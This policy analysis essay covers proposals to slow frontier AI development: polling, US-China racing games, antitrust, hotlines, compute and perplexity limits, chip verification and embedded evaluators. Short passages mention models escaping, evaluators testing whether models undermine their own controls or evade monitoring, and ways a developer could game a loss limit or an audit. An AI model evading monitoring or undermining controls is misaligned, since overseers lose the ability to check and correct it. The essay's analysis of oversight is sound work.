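Amodei's second essay, six weeks later, was much tougher than the draft, since its principles would let the government block training runs as well as releases. It is unclear which version Anthropic would fight for if Congress offered a choice. On 1 December, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

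### What the public wants

Politicians who reject an AI slowdown can't easily blame voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Another 27 per cent said the pace was "about right", and 8 per cent said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

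The result doesn't seem to be a reaction to the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same figure, 63 per cent, in February, months before the Hugging Face incident. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 per cent did, so the two polls are not strictly comparable. YouGov (2026) found 66 per cent of Republicans saying "too quickly" at the start of June, 12 points more than AP-NORC found in September. Trump's open opposition to a slowdown may have changed some of his supporters' minds in between, or the gap may come from how the pollsters asked the question.

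People who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about their job, their electricity bill or their child's homework, and may not want a law to slow it. A poll tests support for slowing AI better if it makes people choose between caution and something they would have to give up. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that came close to this. Eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC found a similar order of priorities when it asked about each separately. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same about competing with China.

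So there is public support for slowing down, but it is not clear that this support decides many votes. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of respondents chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Mike Johnson, who ruled out a moratorium in September, will no longer decide which bills reach a vote in the House. Democratic committee chairs can then hold hearings on AI and demand documents and testimony from companies, so outsiders may learn more about incidents like the July hack even if no bill passes.

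Passing a federal AI law will still be difficult. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI, and he can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate before they reach him. Congress could attach AI rules to a bill the president badly wants, such as a defence bill, but rules passed this way tend to be modest.

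The FRONTIER Act has the best claim to bipartisan support of any bill, and it is mainly about evaluation. It might lead to a delay if a licensed evaluator found serious problems, but it falls far short of the Sanders-Casar ban. The election has therefore made oversight of frontier AI considerably more likely and a deliberate slowdown only somewhat more likely.

### How much of the claim survives

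Calls to slow a technology have sometimes been heeded. In 1974, biologists stopped promising experiments under pressure only from their colleagues, and in 2014 a government paused research it had been funding. Neither pause was a response to a catastrophe.

So far, no government has limited how fast companies may improve frontier models, and no group of rival AI companies has agreed to slow down together. Nearly four years of calls to slow down have instead led to voluntary commitments, reporting rules and audits. Some companies have slowed parts of their work, as OpenAI did in August and Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but each set its own terms and could change them.

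This record is a good reason to doubt that the United States will soon adopt a pause lasting years, let alone MIRI's treaty, but a much weaker reason to dismiss a short waiting period for new models. Three years ago, none of the companies that would have had to slow down was asking to, but now their own leaders are asking for something like a waiting period. Most of the public also thinks AI is moving too fast, and biologists have accepted longer delays.

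Another serious incident could quickly change the odds of a slowdown. The White House paused virus research about three months after the laboratory accidents of 2014, and the accord came about two months after the Hugging Face hack. With the accord, the government chose a much weaker measure than a pause, partly because Trump believes that China would take advantage of anything stronger.

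## Would rival companies and countries keep to a slower pace?

Whether China would take advantage of an American slowdown depends on what each country would gain by winning the AI race and what both would lose if anyone lost control of AI.

### When racing pays

Suppose countries A and B each choose, at the same time, either to race towards superintelligence or to hold back. The scores below are illustrative, and higher is better. The middle column leaves out the danger of losing control. In the last column, any race, by one country or both, has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that lowers each country's score by 20 points, so a race reduces each country's expected score by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points.

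| What they choose | Scores without the danger (A, B) | Scores with the danger (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2. A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| 3. A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| 4. Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the danger, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, when they would have got 3 each by holding back.

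Once the danger is counted, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so neither country has a reason to break the deal. But if B races, A still does better by racing, because B's race exposes A to the disaster anyway. The outcome is stable whether both countries hold back or both race, and game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

Which of the two happens depends on what each country expects. Let *c* be the expected cost of the danger and *q* the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. A's expected scores are:

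Holding back: 3*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)

Racing: 4*q* + (1 − *q*) − *c*

Holding back is at least as good for A as racing when *q*, the chance A sees of B holding back, is at least 1/*c*. If *c* is 2 points, A needs to see at least a 50 per cent chance. If *c* is 4 points, 25 per cent is enough. If *c* is below 1 point, A does better by racing however much it trusts B, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. B makes the same calculation, so A also has to consider whether B trusts A. Two governments could both be terrified of superintelligence and still race because each doubted that the other would hold back.

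### A model in which a moratorium pays

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a more detailed game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interests. Two states each choose to race or pause, and five quantities determine how well they do:

- Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the follower.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and a state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, so when *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing.
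- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale. Both states pay it, whoever caused the disaster.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint improves a state's chance of winning.
- *s* is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

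Let *L* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures how much racing improves the odds against a rival that pauses. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1

If the rival races, a state should pause only when

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*L*/(1 − *s*) − 1

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with σ at 0.1, both states race if the cost is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between these two thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause only if it is confident enough that the other will. The formulas imply that each must be about 79 per cent confident at a cost of 2, but only about 20 per cent confident at a cost of 5.

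A score of zero in this race means total defeat by the rival. A leader who thought defeat was as bad as human extinction would therefore put *C* at zero and race, while one who thought extinction was much worse could easily put it above 1.6. Much of the disagreement about whether countries would hold back may therefore be about how bad it would be for the United States to lose to China, or the reverse.

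A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8. A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once *C* reaches about 1.4, the leader should pause even if the follower races, but the follower shouldn't join the pause until *C* reaches about 3.6. In this model, the chip controls that Amodei wants would give China more reason to race if they widened the American lead.

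The result depends heavily on some assumptions. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. If the risk were 1 per cent, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 3.8. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing removes the risk completely and that somebody still wins safely when both states pause. The model therefore gives more support to waiting until superintelligence is safe than to a permanent ban, under which nobody would get the winner's score.

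Both states also agree on how bad a disaster would be, know who is ahead, and choose only once. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a moratorium, while uncertainty about who is ahead would leave more. They admit that a government facing an election may not act in its country's long-term interest.

They think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see the danger. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including opinion polls, the founding of government AI safety institutes and Biden's executive order. Trump has since revoked the order, so it is poor evidence of what the United States would do now. The algebra is sound, but two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and that is a reason to check the assumptions carefully.

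### What the companies did after 12 September

Companies face a similar game with more players. Suppose a company has four serious rivals and will hold back only if it sees at least a 50 per cent chance that all of them will. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 84 per cent likely to hold back, because 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. One reckless company can therefore stop four careful ones from holding back. Leicht and Singer were already worried about this in September. Leicht pointed out that some frontier companies were not on board, and that the danger would be almost as great if just one major developer defected.

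Since Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay, Anthropic and OpenAI have each taken some of the steps he asked for. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI also halted some training in September, and Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and delayed its next pretraining run.

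Meanwhile, companies kept competing. Meta introduced its most capable models on 12 October and claimed state-of-the-art results on tasks for AI agents. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. On 10 November, Musk predicted that his company's next model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to the International Business Times UK. That ambition seems inconsistent with his wish for everyone to slow down, unless he means to slow down only when the others do.

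Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom industry expert, had predicted something like this when he told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

The companies' conduct fits Ma's view, but it also fits a stag hunt, in which each company would hold back if it trusted the rest to do the same. In either case, we would expect companies to take small, easy steps but not to make a large sacrifice alone. A better test is whether a company supports a law that would bind both it and its rivals. Amodei has asked for such a law, which counts against Ma's view, though the draft bill that Amodei's company circulated in October contained no rule on pace.

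A law could also make trust less important. Under the table's first set of scores, a fine worth more than 1 point would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. The US government could impose such fines on American companies, but nobody can reliably impose them on the United States or China. Cheating among American companies is therefore much easier to prevent than cheating between countries, if Congress wants to prevent it.

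### Antitrust

Until Congress acts, the companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down, and antitrust law may forbid that even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do unsafe work, and the court rejected this defence.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

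Public statements alone are fairly weak evidence for the subscribers trying to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, because several executives can want the same thing without having agreed to do it. But a company that wanted its rivals to trust it would have to go further, by promising to hold back if they did and asking them to promise the same. These promises would help the companies hold back together instead of racing, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

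The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust*, which it published in November. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify which conversations are safe, such as those about testing methods. However, it wouldn't stop customers from bringing their own lawsuits, so cautious lawyers might still advise companies not to discuss limits on training. Most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress set the pace itself, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal.

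### China's answer to Amodei

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

Guo was replying to an essay in which Amodei wrote that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he called for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A Chinese official could reject the restrictions without having decided whether a mutual slowdown would be a good idea.

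Chinese commentators focused on the restrictions. Qi argued in the state-run Global Times that American companies calling for a slowdown and American officials opposing one both want to contain China. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the companies' warnings a "face-saving excuse" for huge investments that hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

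These comments show what the Chinese authorities are willing to see published, which may not be what they think in private. But the suspicion is reasonable. If China were ahead and its leading company proposed that everyone slow down while China cut off America's supply of chips, few people in Washington would believe the offer was sincere.

Singer doesn't expect China's rejection to be permanent. He thinks it probably reflects China's rivalry with the United States, and that China may change its position as its companies find more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has already called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. This suggests that some powerful Chinese officials see losing control of AI as a bad outcome, although "security risks" could also mean political dissent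 or foreign hackers.

China's leaders have since sounded more cooperative. Xi told Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete (Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)). In October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither Xi nor Wang offered to slow down, and rules for AI could just as easily be technical standards that suit Chinese exporters as limits on training.

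### The incident hotline

Trump and Xi agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council used almost the same words but kept the term "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two leaders also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

On the day of the September meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

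His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded keener on the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as well as warnings about serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

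A hotline between the United States and China could affect the AI race, though it wouldn't slow either country down or reveal whether either was secretly training a larger model. If China warned the United States that one of its models had escaped, American officials would learn that China takes the danger seriously enough to admit an embarrassing failure. That should make them somewhat more confident that China would keep to a deal. But if China hid an escape and the Americans found out, the hotline would have done more harm than good.

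The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. But they didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each had many more than in 1963. Even if the AI hotline works well, an agreement on the pace of AI development could come too late to matter.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). So the two governments can agree on some restraint while competing, though this promise was probably easy to make, since neither president gains much by letting AI start a war. At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could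 constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

### How large the American lead is

If the two countries can't agree, the United States can slow down alone only until China catches up. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and China continues at full speed. If American companies stopped completely, the lead would be gone in nine months. If they worked at half speed, it would last 18 months, but they would make only nine months' progress in that time. Either way, the United States delays its progress by nine months before losing the lead, and slowing more gently just spreads that delay over a longer period.

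An American pause could last longer if China depends on copying American models. If Chinese companies could progress at only half their usual speed without new American models to learn from, a complete American pause could last 18 months before they caught up.

Estimates of the lead vary, partly because they measure different things:

- Amodei's figure is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and MIRI's is about six.
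- Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent.
- Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the technology around them.

The 2.7 per cent is hard to convert into time, because the last few points on a test may take a week or a year to gain. It also covers only models that outsiders can test. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones, so the true lead may be larger. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but there is less public information about them.

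Bessent's estimate is about chips, and China can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in AI, because its companies can buy some American chips, rent others in foreign data centres, and copy American models. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on purchases and rentals on 16 November. If the new restrictions work, the American lead in models could grow over the next year or two, but Chinese companies have got round earlier controls, and Bessent helps run the policy he was praising.

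So 6 to 12 months seems the most reasonable estimate for now. That is long enough for the waiting periods Amodei proposes, but not for the extra year or two he wants for research unless China also slows down.

### Would China keep to a deal?

China would be strongly tempted to cheat. It is behind, so in the moratorium model it has more to gain from racing while its rival pauses. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has pointed to the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. China's leaders talk about keeping AI under human control, but they can say this without giving anything up, and they have never publicly proposed a limit on how fast AI improves. If the American government slowed its companies because it trusted such statements,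 and that trust proved mistaken, it could lose a lead that it might never regain.

On the other hand, an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power as much as it would threaten American leaders. China is also behind, so a deal that froze both countries' progress would at least stop the gap from growing. The United States has never offered China a mutual slowdown. The essay China rejected in September was by the head of an American company, who wanted his government to keep Chinese companies short of chips.

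## Can a slowdown be measured and enforced?

If the United States offered China a mutual slowdown and China took the offer seriously, negotiators would have to decide what to limit, how to observe it and who could make a developer stop. Congress would face the same problems if it slowed only American companies, but they would be easier to solve because a government can give its inspectors legal powers over companies at home.

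### Limiting compute

Most proposals limit training compute, mainly because it is easy to count. A developer knows before a run starts how many chips it will use and for how long, so a regulator can step in before the model exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call their version a "Compute Pause Button". They prefer compute limits to limits based on tests of dangerous abilities, because testers can miss dangers they didn't anticipate.

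The European Union's AI Act already sets a compute threshold. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties, but can continue training.

Better training methods let developers build more capable models within a fixed compute limit, so Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the limit, partly by watching for models that match earlier results with less compute. That is sensible, but the experts would need to know about improvements that companies usually keep secret.

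### Limiting perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed measuring what comes out of pretraining instead of what goes in. His yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and then finds out which word did. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If the words that actually appeared had probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

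(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives three words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

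OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Because these differences are small, a limit on loss would have to be precise to within one or two hundredths.

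*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, progress in prediction is the main thing to track. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit also accounts for better algorithms, because they lower a model's perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) records this point from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity.

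Perplexity also stays useful when ordinary tests become too easy. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found that they were not enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

We can also use the data to estimate how soon a limit would start to matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The new rate is less certain, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change may be a measurement artefact.

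### What perplexity misses

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Jared Kaplan of Anthropic as calling loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". But Kaplan also sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his post, where a higher ability score is better:

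| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining strength barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has started to improve quickly again, so the measure is more useful now than it would have been then, but nobody knows how long that will last.

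The second drawback is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that split text into tokens in an odd way or trained its model to do something other than predict the next token, since the company might have good scientific reasons. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also train a model a little further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

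Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). This objection is more serious than the one about gaming because a company could obey the limit honestly and still do riskier work.

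Another, simpler problem is that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test. The third party would have to keep the test secret, since a model trained on the answers would get an excellent score.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has separately proposed reporting how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. These measures cover much of what perplexity misses, but most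 require more judgement, so companies could dispute the results.

Several limits would be harder to evade than one, because a company that had to stop on reaching any of them would have to game them all. Larsen and colleagues would welcome a perplexity limit even on its own, but they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If they are right, a perplexity limit alone would do little to prevent recursive self-improvement.

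### Finding and watching the chips

Whatever a slowdown limits, inspectors need to detect unreported training runs. Code is easy to hide, but the chips for frontier training are hard to make in secret because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Data centres also use a lot of electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 60,000 American homes. Power companies and neighbours can notice a site like that, and analysts can spot it in satellite images.

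Scher and colleagues base the verification rules in MIRI's draft treaty on these facts. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through purchase records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would then check how owners used the chips, at first through continuous physical access to them. The United States and China could each make their own checks, so neither would have to rely on the other's findings.

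The last step, determining what the chips are being used for, is the hardest. In pretraining, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas chips that serve customers usually work in much smaller groups, so inspectors might tell the two apart by monitoring the traffic between chips. Reinforcement learning would be harder to spot because the model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. A perplexity limit also misses reinforcement learning.

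Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues accept this as a drawback of the treaty, and they want chips that could report their own use without frequent inspections.

The Compute Pause Button relies more on such chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that stop after a set number of operations, need a renewable licence to keep working, run only approved models, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. They would combine these with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas. They admit that some of these tools, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

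| Part of the system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | The United States enforces them, with some smuggling |
| Compute thresholds in law | The EU's threshold triggers safety duties but forbids nothing |
| Checks on a chip's location | Nvidia has built optional software |
| Worldwide registry of chips | Proposal only |
| International inspections of data centres | Proposal only |
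| Limits and licences built into chips | Designs and early research |

Governments could start a registry and inspections without waiting for new technology, though they would still need to agree on the rules and hire people who understand data centres. Special chips would take longer because engineers need years to design and manufacture them, and the millions of AI chips already in use would lack the new features. A pause that began in 2027 would therefore depend mostly on in-person inspections.

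### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators might see what a company has learned and how it uses its newest model, which someone counting chips from outside can't. The six METR staff at Anthropic have company hardware, a workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a requirement that evaluators own no shares in the company they assess.

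METR's first reports under these rules show that a company can withhold a lot from the public even when its evaluators see nearly everything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

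The access did allow METR to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The claim about the threshold would have been hard to argue from the public version of Anthropic's report alone.

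OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as OpenAI's assessors. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's staff spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

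Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, soon complained that OpenAI had limited the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo Research may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports.

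Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but several researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he thinks the programme may satisfy the less demanding White House accord.

Even evaluators with good access can't establish some of the facts that a slowdown would depend on. They can report that they found no forbidden training run, but a company might have hidden one or carried it out elsewhere. After reviewing another of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not be robust to a developer who tried to game the review. Evaluators also can't conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it didn't show that ability in their tests.

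Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for regulators, which can demand documents and punish a bank that lies. METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Congress could give evaluators a legal right of access and make it a crime to mislead them. Evaluators could then probably enforce Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait at a handful of American companies fairly well, because they would mainly need to check when each model finished training and what staff used it for afterwards. They would be much less useful for verifying a pause in a country that didn't let them in.

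### Export controls in June 2026

The US government has already shown that it can take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers regained access on 1 July.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, describes how this happened without a licensing law. An executive order that month had asked companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it called the arrangement voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement. Officials could still insist by using export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners, without a new vote in Congress. OpenAI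 also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies have a strong reason to agree to such requests after seeing a rival lose its best products for almost three weeks.

So the government can halt deployment quickly, at least when a company runs the model on servers it controls. The government could also tell at once whether Anthropic had obeyed, by checking whether customers still had access to the models.

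Halting training would be harder to enforce and to verify. Export controls cover transfers to foreigners, but a company can train a model in Texas without sending anything abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee also counts as an export, so officials could use that rule to obstruct a company with many foreign researchers, but it would be a clumsy way to control training. And customers wouldn't notice if a company continued a training run it had promised to stop.

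Congress could give an agency power over training, as Amodei proposes. AI companies rent much of their compute from a few cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the agency could order a provider to shut down a training run even if the developer refused to stop it. For enforcement between countries, the draft treaty relies on sanctions, visa bans, controls on chip-making equipment and, if these fail, action to disrupt the forbidden project. Such threats might work against a small country, but whether they could restrain the United States or China depends on how willing each already is to comply.

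### How fast a limit would leak

Better algorithms would weaken a compute limit within a couple of years. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took four times as much compute as MIRI's treaty would allow. At the estimated rate, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the limit 16 months later, in May 2026. For a model trained with ten times the limit, the wait would be about 27 months. Algorithms may be improving faster now, which would shorten both periods.

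A perplexity limit would not loosen in this way, but companies could keep finding better methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues worry that these methods might leak or be stolen. A company that broke the limit could also use them all at once and improve its models very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit pretraining research too, which again raises the problem of policing what scientists study.

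Open-weight models would weaken a limit on AI development immediately, but only partly. The limit couldn't take back models that people have already downloaded. If it didn't cover open-weight developers, and they really are about four months behind, they could reach the frontier in about four months, or later if they depend on copying the leaders. If it did cover them, openly available models would mostly stay at the level already released, though people could still improve them with further training, which can need far less compute than starting from scratch.

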